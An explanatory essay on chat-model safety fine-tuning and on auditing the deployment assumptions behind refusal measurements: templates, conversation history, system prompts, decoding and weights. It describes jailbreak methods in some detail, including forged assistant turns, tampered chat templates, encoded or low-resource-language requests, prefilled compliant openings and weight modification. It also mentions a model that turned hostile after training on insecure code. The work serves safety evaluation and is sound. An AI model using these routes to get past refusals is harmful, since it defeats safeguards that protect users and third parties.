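# The unstated deployment assumptions behind safety fine-tuning, and how to audit them

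## How a chat model is trained for safety and then run

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It comes late in training, when the model can already write fluently about almost anything, including things the developer does not want it to explain. Developers train and then test the model for safety under particular conditions: one fixed conversation format, a real exchange of messages, certain standing instructions, an ordinary method of picking words, and a model unchanged since training. People who run the model later sometimes change these conditions, by accident or on purpose, and the refusals can then weaken or disappear.

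### Tokens and the base model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens; Beam's has about 152,000 (Reflection AI, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write this in *ChatBug* as p(· | x₁, …, xₙ). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

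In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, this lowers the average of −log p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Olmo 3 is a useful example because its maker, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to help it handle long documents.

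Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since documents of both kinds exist. Later training changes which continuations are likely, but Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation explains that chat models still only continue a sequence of tokens.

### How developers teach a refusal

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on pairs of prompts and responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). For safety, many of the prompts are harmful requests and the responses decline them. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small example with 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, each paired with one of eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. Without the harmless examples, a model could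 learn to refuse every request.

Commercial recipes are more elaborate, though safety remains a small share of the data. To build Beam, Reflection AI trained a separate safety and alignment model, and safety examples made up 1.6% of its SFT set. A model given the company's safety policy wrote several candidate answers to each request, with reasoning. A second model removed answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and a third rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained on the results with the policy removed, so that the new model had to produce the principles without seeing it. Some examples were conversations with harmful material in earlier turns, and for these Reflection trained only on the last turn, where the model recovers and refuses. For Olmo 3, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million SFT examples,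 including 49,373 from one safety collection and 10,957 from another.

In preference training, the developer supplies pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 uses a common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs without a separate model to score replies. In a safety pair, the better reply to a harmful request would be the refusal.

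In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer rewards each one, and training makes well-rewarded replies more likely. For mathematics, the scorer can be a simple rule that checks the answer. No such rule works for refusals, so Reflection used another language model as judge. The judge passed a reply to a harmless request if it answered the request, and a reply to a harmful request if it refused or "pivoted", meaning it offered help with a different, safe goal. The training mix had five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

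These two aims conflict. In the Beam figures, the safety model's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during reinforcement learning, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A final stage merged the safety model with a more capable one, which lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. The safety score of Olmo 3.1 32B also changed between stages. Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* reports 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 for the finished model.

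Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that the training method also affects the internal computation behind a refusal. They taught three open models to refuse by SFT, by SFT on reasoning that justified each safety decision, and by a form of preference training. No single method spread refusal over many components, preserved general ability and still allowed small, targeted edits to correct refusals.

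### One conversation, step by step

The way people access a model determines who controls the steps between a question and its answer. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs only on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model, such as Olmo 3 or Beam, is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter.

Suppose a person asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and the model answers that the sun is. The person then asks which is closer, and the software has to produce a second reply.

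**The messages and their roles.** The software keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for standing instructions. The new question makes no sense without the earlier exchange, so the whole list has to go in again. With a hosted model, the caller, usually a company's program, supplies the list. Anthropic's interface keeps no memory between requests by default, so the caller sends the full history each time. That history includes the model's earlier answer about the sun, and Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. Someone typing into the company's chat window controls only the user messages. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the files writes the list.

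The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. An astronomy site might use it to ask for short answers suited to children. On a hosted model, the business that builds the product normally writes the system prompt, and Anthropic provides a separate field for it. On an open-weight model, the person running the model can write any system prompt or none.

**The chat template.** A model has no built-in notion of who is speaking, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. The chat template supplies one. It is a small program that flattens the list of messages into a single sequence, with special tokens to show where each turn begins, whose it is and where it ends. Jiang and colleagues write a single question in this form:

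x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

Here ⊕ joins pieces end to end, b and e are the tokens that begin and end a turn, r₁ is the user's role marker, m is the message and r₂ is the assistant's role marker. With a system prompt s, questions m₁ and m₂ and the earlier answer a₁, the conversation about the moon becomes:

b ⊕ r₀ ⊕ s ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m₁ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ a₁ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m₂ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where r₀ marks the system role. The sequence stops just after an opening for the assistant. That opening cues a reply, and if the software leaves it out, Hugging Face warns, the model may carry on writing the user's message. The markers differ between models, even between two models that developers fine-tuned from the same base.

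A hosted provider applies the template on its own servers. Jiang and colleagues managed to alter it from outside with GPT-3.5, but the interfaces of Gemini and Claude gave them no way to do so. An open-weight model's template is distributed with the weights, and the person running the model can edit it. Developers tend to release full-size weights, which volunteers often compress and repackage for ordinary computers. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files in the most common compressed format on Hugging Face's site, with 3,130 distinct templates among them.

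The model now takes in the whole sequence and computes the probabilities for the next token. For example, after producing "The", it might give "moon" a probability of 90%, "Moon" 8% and "nearer" 2%. These numbers are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over many thousands of other tokens. The weights determine the probabilities. A hosted provider keeps the weights private, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change them.

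**The decoding rule.** The software then uses these probabilities to choose a token. The simplest rule is to always take the most probable one. More often the software draws at random, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the figures above stay the same. At T = 2 they become roughly 69%, 21% and 10%, and as T approaches zero the probability of "moon" approaches 100%. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens by keeping only the k most probable (top-k) or the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p). A hosted provider runs this step and decides which settings callers can change. For an open-weight model, the person running it chooses the settings, often by accepting the defaults. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*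 (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ollama, a popular program for running such models locally, uses a default temperature of 0.8.

The last two steps repeat for each token until the model produces the end-of-turn token, and the software shows the person the reply that the moon is closer.

The same loop produces refusals. If the second question had been harmful, the model would have declined because fine-tuning had made the opening words of a refusal the likely continuation of that sequence. No step in this path would have inspected the question and blocked it. Developers can add separate filters around the model, and a hosted provider can make callers go through them, but safety fine-tuning changes only the probabilities of the possible continuations.

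### How developers score safety

A safety test needs a set of harmful requests and a judge that decides what each reply amounts to. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share that get a harmful reply:

attack success rate = (number of harmful replies ÷ number of requests) × 100%

Researchers use it even when the "attack" is a request with no trickery. Jiang and colleagues gave the Llama-2 chat model 520 such requests from a collection called AdvBench. One judge counted harmful replies to 0.4% of them, and another counted none.

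The rates of refusal and harmful help may not add up to 100%, because many replies are neither. Some change the subject, answer only in generalities or are gibberish, and each test has its own rule for them. A good test also includes harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), for instance, pairs 420 harmful prompts with 350 harmless ones.

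Reflection tested Beam on 100 human-written conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm. In about half of them, the user tries to get around the model's refusals. Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones. An answer to a harmful request counted as a failure even when it left out the dangerous details, so the 88.9% may understate how safely Beam responded. A language model judged the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample of 600.

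Not every judge is that dependable. The crudest looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts any reply without them as a successful attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the replies of three models in several ways. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. In 31 of 50 cases that the researchers inspected by hand, the model had merely translated the request back into English, which helps no one. Language models can also miss harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 replies. Three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones, while a classifier built for the job caught 97% but raised more false alarms. An attack success rate is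 therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

The measured attack success rate also depends on the number of tries. Many tests count a request as a successful attack if any of K replies is harmful. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries with the same model.

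### What stays fixed

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a model's reply as R = L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ is the configuration: the system prompt, temperature, rest of the decoding rule and any other settings. They omit φ when a study considers only one configuration.

Safety training and scoring usually use one template, one default system prompt, one decoding rule and one set of weights from the first request to the last. Reflection ran every model in its comparison at temperature 1 with high reasoning effort. It also reran the test with hostile system prompts and with compressed weights, which many developers do not do, but the 88.9% figure comes from the standard configuration.

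Even a careful developer can change the configuration before release without testing the effect. Ai2's *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid*, a record of the settings behind those models, prescribes one template for training and evaluating the newer "Instruct" models and a slightly different one for release, with an added system prompt that gives the model's name. An earlier 7-billion-parameter model used a slightly different template in its later training stages than in the first because of a "minor miscommunication" between teams. Changes this small may well be harmless, but a score from a single configuration cannot show whether they are, because the developer did not vary φ while measuring.

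## What a deployment assumption is

A deployment assumption is a condition that held while a developer measured a model's safety and must still hold for the measurement to support any conclusion. Examples include "the chat template is the one the developer shipped" and "every earlier assistant message in the conversation came from the model".

### The definition

If the request is the user's latest message, the configuration is everything else that fixes the reply:

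c = (t, h, s, d, w)

where t is the chat template, h the conversation history, s the system prompt, d the decoding rule and w the weights. Let c₀ be the configuration in which the developer ran the safety test, and let D be the distribution of requests in that test: which harmful requests it contains and in what proportions. The harm rate H(c) is the probability that a stated judge marks the reply as harmful when the request comes from D and the model runs in configuration c. A test estimates it with the attack success rate. A safety claim then has the form

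H(c₀) ≤ ε

for some small ε, such as 2%.

Real conversations have histories that no test contained, so nobody deploys a model in exactly c₀. Anyone who relies on the claim therefore reads it more broadly, as H(c) ≤ ε for any c that meets conditions A₁, …, Aₖ. Each condition is a deployment assumption. Some fix a component of c completely (the weights are the tested ones), while others only restrict it (the history may be any genuine exchange).

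To find out whether safety depends on an assumption A, a tester changes the configuration so that A fails and the other assumptions still hold. Call the result c_A. The assumption is load-bearing if

H(c_A) − H(c₀) > δ

where δ is a margin chosen in advance. Otherwise it is idle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm rate is 1% in the tested configuration, 1.5% without the system prompt and 12% with a forged history. With δ at 3 percentage points, the genuine history is load-bearing and the system prompt is idle. If the harm rate without the system prompt were 3.5%, the assumption would still count as idle, although the claim of at most 2% would be false there. A developer who wants the test to catch every such case has to set δ no higher than ε − H(c₀), here one point.

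An assumption's label depends on how the tester broke it. A tester can delete a system prompt, shorten it or replace it with a hostile one, and each change gives a different c_A with its own harm rate. Testing one assumption at a time can also miss a dependence on two together. If the system prompt and the fine-tuned weights are each enough to produce refusals, removing either one changes little, so both look idle, but removing both could raise the harm rate sharply.

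The term "load-bearing" was used earlier in planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book about a method that began in military planning, Dewar uses it for the assumptions that a plan's success depends on most. In a plan for a romantic dinner, one such assumption is that the guest is free that evening.

### Contracts and driverless cars

In software and hardware verification, engineers use assume-guarantee contracts to state the conditions under which a guarantee holds. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its inputs and G is what it guarantees about its outputs whenever A holds. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) gives the example of a component that takes two numbers x and y, assumes that y ≠ 0, and guarantees the output x/y. If y is zero, the component can output anything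 without breaking the contract. Formally, a component with possible behaviours M satisfies the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G, so the contract does not restrict its behaviours outside A.

A safety claim for a language model has the same form. A is the assumption that the configuration meets the conditions and the request comes from D, and G is the guarantee that the reply is harmless. Because a model sometimes fails even when A holds, the claim is closer to a probabilistic contract, in which G holds with probability p if A does, where p is at least 1 − ε here. *Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts of this kind for AI agents, with three layers of checks in which each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. A hosted model fits this pattern because the provider's server guarantees the intact template that the model's safety claim assumes.

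The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can write A first and then prove that the component satisfies the contract, whereas a model developer trains and measures first, then has to work out which conditions the measurement relied on. A contract also doesn't specify what happens outside A, which the load-bearing test is a way to find out. Contract theory does offer a clear account of improvement, though. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) treats refining a contract as relaxing its assumptions and strengthening its guarantees. A developer who gets the same harm rate without needing a particular system prompt has refined the safety claim in this sense.

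For driverless cars, the equivalent is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which engineers designed the driving system to operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists rain, fog, light, time of day, road markings, type of road and geographical area among the conditions that a fully automated vehicle must recognise. The manufacturer sets the limits, and the vehicle must detect when a condition no longer holds and stop safely when it reaches a boundary. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for such vehicles in June 2026, and a draft summarised by the law firm Sidley also required manufacturers to describe the ODD.

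Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the idea to general AI models. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm, and Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly evaluate a general model's safety without a defined set of operating conditions either. Khlaaf's version is broader than the configuration c because it includes the field of use, the people involved and the groups a system might harm.

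Safety fine-tuning by itself gives a chat model no equivalent of the car pulling over when it leaves its ODD. If someone forges its history, the model keeps producing text. Detectors for unusual inputs exist, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that they compare an input with the training data, which does not establish whether the system is inside its ODD. A forged history may look ordinary, so such a detector could miss it.

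### Four distinctions

Safety reports state some of their deployment assumptions and leave others out. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that its researchers used each open model's suggested temperature, top-k and top-p throughout the evaluation, so a reader can see that the results do not cover other settings. Far fewer safety reports mention batching, in which a server runs several people's requests through the model at once. Batching can slightly alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic, and so occasionally change which token the model picks. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, points out that evaluators measure a refusal on a single request and then treat it as evidence about a server that works in batches. Batching is not a separate component of c, whose five components cover the main parts of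 a configuration and can be extended. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book, unwelcome surprises often trace back to an assumption that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

Batching also provides an example of a nearly idle assumption. On three small models, automatic scoring suggested that changing the batch altered the safety label for 0.51% of the results. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and found only 17 genuine, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way, so the net effect was slightly towards safety. A further experiment varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect, but it could only have detected an effect of 4.7 points or more. The result therefore supports calling that assumption idle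 at a margin of five points but is inconclusive at a margin of one point.

Some deployment assumptions affect how safely a model behaves. For example, Fogel and colleagues compared open models with and without a safety-oriented system prompt and chat template. Together, they raised refusals of malicious requests by an average of 12.5% over the base configuration. A developer who tested with both in place could not expect the same score if a customer deployed the model without them.

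A load-bearing assumption is not necessarily fragile. In Dewar's dinner example, the guest's availability is always load-bearing, but it is much less certain for a first date than for a spouse's birthday. With language models, an assumption's fragility depends a good deal on whether anyone can enforce it. A provider that hosts its model can keep the template intact and the weights unaltered, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) notes that compressing an open-weight model may alter its safety behaviour and that later modification can weaken it.

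Resellers fall between these two cases. They pass customers' requests to a model they say comes from a particular provider. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, observe that the customer cannot check this without some additional mechanism. Among the 50 defences they examined, customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's cooperation. They also define what a customer would want to verify, which is that for every input x, the service's output distribution, S(x), lies within a small distance η of that of the agreed model, M\*(x). If the distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, then the service's harm rate can differ by at most η from the rate measured on the agreed model.

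Finally, an assumption can fail through an attack or by accident. Fogel and colleagues studied chat templates that an attacker had tampered with before other people downloaded them, and recommended controlling who writes templates and where they come from. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) covers training one model to imitate another on harmless material, with no attacker involved. That training alone weakened the trained model's safety, and the attack success rate rose faster and further when the training text used the chat template. The distinction affects which violations a tester should try. An accident produces some typical c_A, so the average harm rate over likely faults is informative. The maximum harm rate matters when there is an attacker, who can search for the worst c_A.

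### What the definition leaves out

An ordinary jailbreak changes the request and leaves the configuration alone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines it as a transformation T that turns a harmful prompt P into a new prompt T(P), which the attacker sends to the same model. In the notation above, D changes and c₀ stays fixed. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, then sent versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques under the same inference conditions. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, although three of the larger models did slightly better on the rewritten prompts. The benchmark leaves out altered weights and attacks over several turns, and the attacker has no access to the system prompt. A good score is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves when its configuration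 changes.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a developer used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. A broken deployment assumption is one kind, a shift in c, and it can matter because a model's refusals partly depend on the setting where it learned them. New topics and new slang are shifts in D. Treating c separately is useful because a developer can list its components and check or lock several of them, but can't do this for everything people might ask.

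A wrong specification is a different problem from a false deployment assumption. Suppose a company's policy allows a type of medical advice that turns out to be dangerous. The model gives that advice, and the judge applies the same policy and passes every reply. The measured harm rate is zero, and all the deployment assumptions hold. Khlaaf stresses that a system can cause harm by meeting its specification. A driverless car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, but it also needs a separate safety rule against cutting in so sharply that other drivers have to brake hard. Auditing the configuration would not reveal that the safety rule was missing.

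### Hard cases

Suppose a user pastes a very long series of invented dialogues into one message, each showing an assistant answering harmful questions, and ends with a harmful question of their own. The conversation history is still genuine, so this is a jailbreak. If a company's program submits the same dialogues as separate earlier turns, the history is false and a deployment assumption has failed. The words may be nearly identical, but the provider could check the roles of the submitted messages in the second case, while in the first it can only examine the text.

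Context length can also be a deployment assumption. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested a system prompt as a defence against four known jailbreaks. The prompt worked well in short contexts, but with enough padding in the context, the model did worse with the prompt than without it. The assumption that the system prompt is present can therefore hold even when the prompt no longer helps. A claim based on short requests should include their length in D.

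A request in a less-used language also changes D but not c, though it can have a larger effect than many configuration changes. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92% in Tajik. The largest developers seem to have mostly fixed this. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, and the gap between widely used and less-used languages was within one point either way for the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

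A model may have a low harm rate in such languages because it failed to understand the questions. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from smaller models that a judge had marked as harmless. It found that 40% were genuine refusals, while about half avoided the requested language or were unusable. The remedy is to name the tested languages in the safety claim. "The user writes in English" is a condition on requests that few providers would want to enforce.

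When a user types text that looks like template tokens, the software determines whether a deployment assumption has failed. If the software converts the text into real special tokens, the user has created a false turn boundary, and the assumption that the template is intact has failed. If it encodes the text as ordinary characters, they remain part of the request. The model may still react to the resemblance, in which case the user has found a jailbreak. Both cases look the same on screen, so a tester has to inspect the tokens that reach the model.

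The hardest case is a model inside an agent, a program that lets it use tools such as a web browser and act on the results. The configuration needs extra components for the available tools and their outputs. A harmful instruction may come from a web page even if the user requests nothing harmful. The judge also has to change, since the agent may cause harm by deleting a file or making a payment even when the text of its reply is innocuous. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark of 16 agents on which none scored above 60% for safety. The average was 68.4% for the safety of content and 30.4% for the safety of behaviour. Because the requests, outputs and judge are all different, it makes more sense to make a separate safety claim for the agent than to treat it as one more violation of the chat model's claim.

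### Where the request ends

These cases are awkward because the system prompt, the user's input and outside content all reach the model as "merely tokens in the same sequence", as Zhou and colleagues put it, and nothing inside current models enforces a boundary between them. Only the software that assembles the sequence keeps these three separate, whereas the weights and the decoding rule are clearly separate from the request.

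The blurred line between request and configuration makes no difference to the model's output, because the same tokens, weights and decoding rule give the same probabilities whoever wrote the tokens. It does affect what a developer can do. A provider can reject a conversation with forged assistant turns, but it cannot forbid users from describing a conversation in their own words. It is therefore useful to draw the line according to who has control. Text that a user can freely write belongs to the request, and anything that the developer, the provider or the business running the model supplies or can check belongs to the configuration. When a case could go either way, testing it under one heading is enough. The main risk is that the people testing jailbreaks and the people testing configurations each leave it to the other, and nobody tests it.

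## Why a refusal learned in one setting can fail in another

Safety fine-tuning teaches refusals mostly in a single configuration. A short argument gives a reason to doubt that they will carry over to others:

1. Training constrains a model's behaviour only in the configurations that it samples.
2. Many different models fit the same training data equally well, and they can behave differently elsewhere.
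3. A cue that never varies in training costs nothing to rely on.
4. Refusals may therefore depend on such cues and weaken when the cues change.

### Testing the argument

Training lowers a model's average loss, a penalty for giving the wrong output. If every training example uses configuration c₀, the model's behavior in other configurations doesn't affect that average. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request in c₀, help with all of them elsewhere, and have a loss no higher than if it refused everywhere. However, training in c₀ also changes what the model does elsewhere, because the same weights produce its output in every configuration. Developers also vary some conditions during training. For example, Reflection AI trained Beam on some conversations that already contained harmful turns. The argument about loss applies only to conditions that training holds constant.

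Researchers call the problem in the second premise underspecification, because the data does not single out one model. A toy example with invented numbers shows how it works. Let u be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let v be 1 when the usual chat template is present and 0 when it is missing. The model refuses with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where

z = a·u + b·u·v − 4

Here a is the weight on harm alone, and b is the weight on harm inside the usual template. Since v is always 1 in training, the data can determine only the sum a + b. If the sum is 6, the model refuses 88% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones with the template, so no test that keeps the template can distinguish a model with a = 6 and b = 0 from one with a = 0 and b = 6. Without the template, the first model still refuses 88% of harmful requests, but the second refuses only 2%.

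*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more realistic example. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to imitate a well-informed character who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 when asked about them. Both solutions fit the training data, but only the first involves a dishonest character, and that dishonesty might show up on other topics.

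The objection to this premise is that some of the models that fit the training data are more likely to result from training than others. Marks and colleagues argue that deep learning probably favours reusing mechanisms from pretraining over building new ones. A base model was trained on a lot of text about harm outside any chat template, so it might be easier for fine-tuning to connect refusals to harm in general. But a rule that is simple to state in English may not be simple for a neural network to learn.

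The toy model also shows how fine-tuning can make refusal depend on a cue that is always present. On a harmful request, the loss is −log σ(z). Its slope is −(1 − σ(z))·u with respect to a and −(1 − σ(z))·u·v with respect to b, so the two slopes are equal when v is always 1. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a and b both start at zero, they therefore rise equally until each is 3. The model then refuses only 27% of harmful requests without the template, even though the template gave no information about which requests were harmful. A real model does not start from zero, and if pretraining has already given it a strong internal signal for harm, fine-tuning may rely mostly on that signal and very little on the template.

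The best evidence against the conclusion is that large models often generalise beyond their training format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon, without any chat formatting. The model changed the subject every time. The newest models from the largest developers also refuse about as reliably in less-used languages as in widely used ones. The argument is therefore a reason to test each constant condition, but we cannot use it to predict which conditions refusals depend on.

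### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails on some inputs because it covers a much narrower range than pretraining, a problem the paper called mismatched generalisation. A model learns many abilities in pretraining that no safety example covers, and it can use them to follow a harmful request without refusing.

Wei and colleagues encoded 32 harmful requests in a standard computer format that looks like gibberish to a person, and asked for encoded replies. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% when the requests were in plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful replies to only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not understand the encoding. The weakness appeared only in models capable enough to read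 the requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem on its own, since each new ability is something else safety training has to cover.

Their other results complicate this account. When they encoded the request but did not ask for an encoded reply, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 9% of requests and Claude v1.3 to none. Both models refused nearly all the rest, so their refusals had generalised quite well to encoded requests. The large failure occurred only when the reply had to be encoded too.

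Wei and colleagues described a second cause, competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Many of the researchers' most successful attacks exploited both causes at once. They could not inspect the companies' training data, so they described their evidence for both explanations as indirect.

Training against one kind of attack did not protect against the others. Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. For each of the 32 requests in the study, however, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded.

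Almost all of these attacks changed the request but not the configuration. The same reasoning extends to configurations, since a model may be able to follow a conversation in a template that its safety training never included, though the experiments did not test this.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and mismatched generalisation is still partly a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called it a prominent explanation but described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support from attacks that combine several techniques. These attacks were based on the hypothesis that a model can resist each technique separately but fail against the combination. The results fit mismatched generalisation, but a combined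 attack might also work just by applying more pressure. Translation was one of the original examples of a mismatch, and the progress on less-used languages suggests that developers can close individual gaps.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety training has its effect. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P(v) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the probability that its base model gives, then

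D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the models agree on every token. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two possible tokens, that the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10% while the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is about 1.15, using natural logarithms. If the fine-tuned model gives 60% and 40% and the base model gives 50% and 50%, it is only about 0.02.

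Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. They then fed every request, with a growing portion of its answer, to a chat model and to the base model behind it, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, these probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens of the answer than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were fairly close to those of a model with no safety training.

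In another test, they supplied the opening words of a refusal to the base models and let them continue. A GPT-4 judge then counted the harmful replies:

| Model and opening | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chat model, no opening supplied | 0% | 2.1% |
| Base model, no opening supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base model, "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Base model, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

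With the longer opening, the base models produced about as few harmful replies as the chat models did on their own. This makes sense because people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help, and a base model has learned that pattern from ordinary text. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies. The chat models began about 96% of their replies with one of a few stock phrases. The base-model test shows only that changing the opening would be enough, and the evidence that fine-tuning had largely worked this way in these chat models comes from the KL measurements.

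Standard training does little to discourage the shortcut. In supervised fine-tuning, the example replies refuse from the first word, because human writers would not naturally start a harmful answer and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training cannot teach it to recover from one. The start of the reply is therefore one more cue that hardly varies in training. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that began with harmful text and then turned into refusals, the fine-tuned model differed more from its base model at later tokens and often resisted attacks better.

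These measurements come from two small, older models. In 2026, Marks and colleagues still described supplying a compliant opening as a common way to get harmful replies. That supports the practical conclusion for newer models, but it is not a repeat of the KL measurement.

### A character for the assistant's role

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe the effect of fine-tuning differently. In their account, a base model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas, in order to predict text by many authors. Later training refines one persona, the Assistant, and makes it the likely speaker in the assistant's turns of a conversation. Refusing harmful requests is part of that character, so a new configuration can weaken refusals by making the text look like something other than a conversation with the Assistant. For example, when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats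 without using chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

The account also explains why the setting of a training example can matter as much as the reply. In work that Marks and colleagues review, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express hostility towards people when discussing unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Their explanation is that secretly adding a security flaw suggests a malicious character, while adding one on request only suggests an obedient one.

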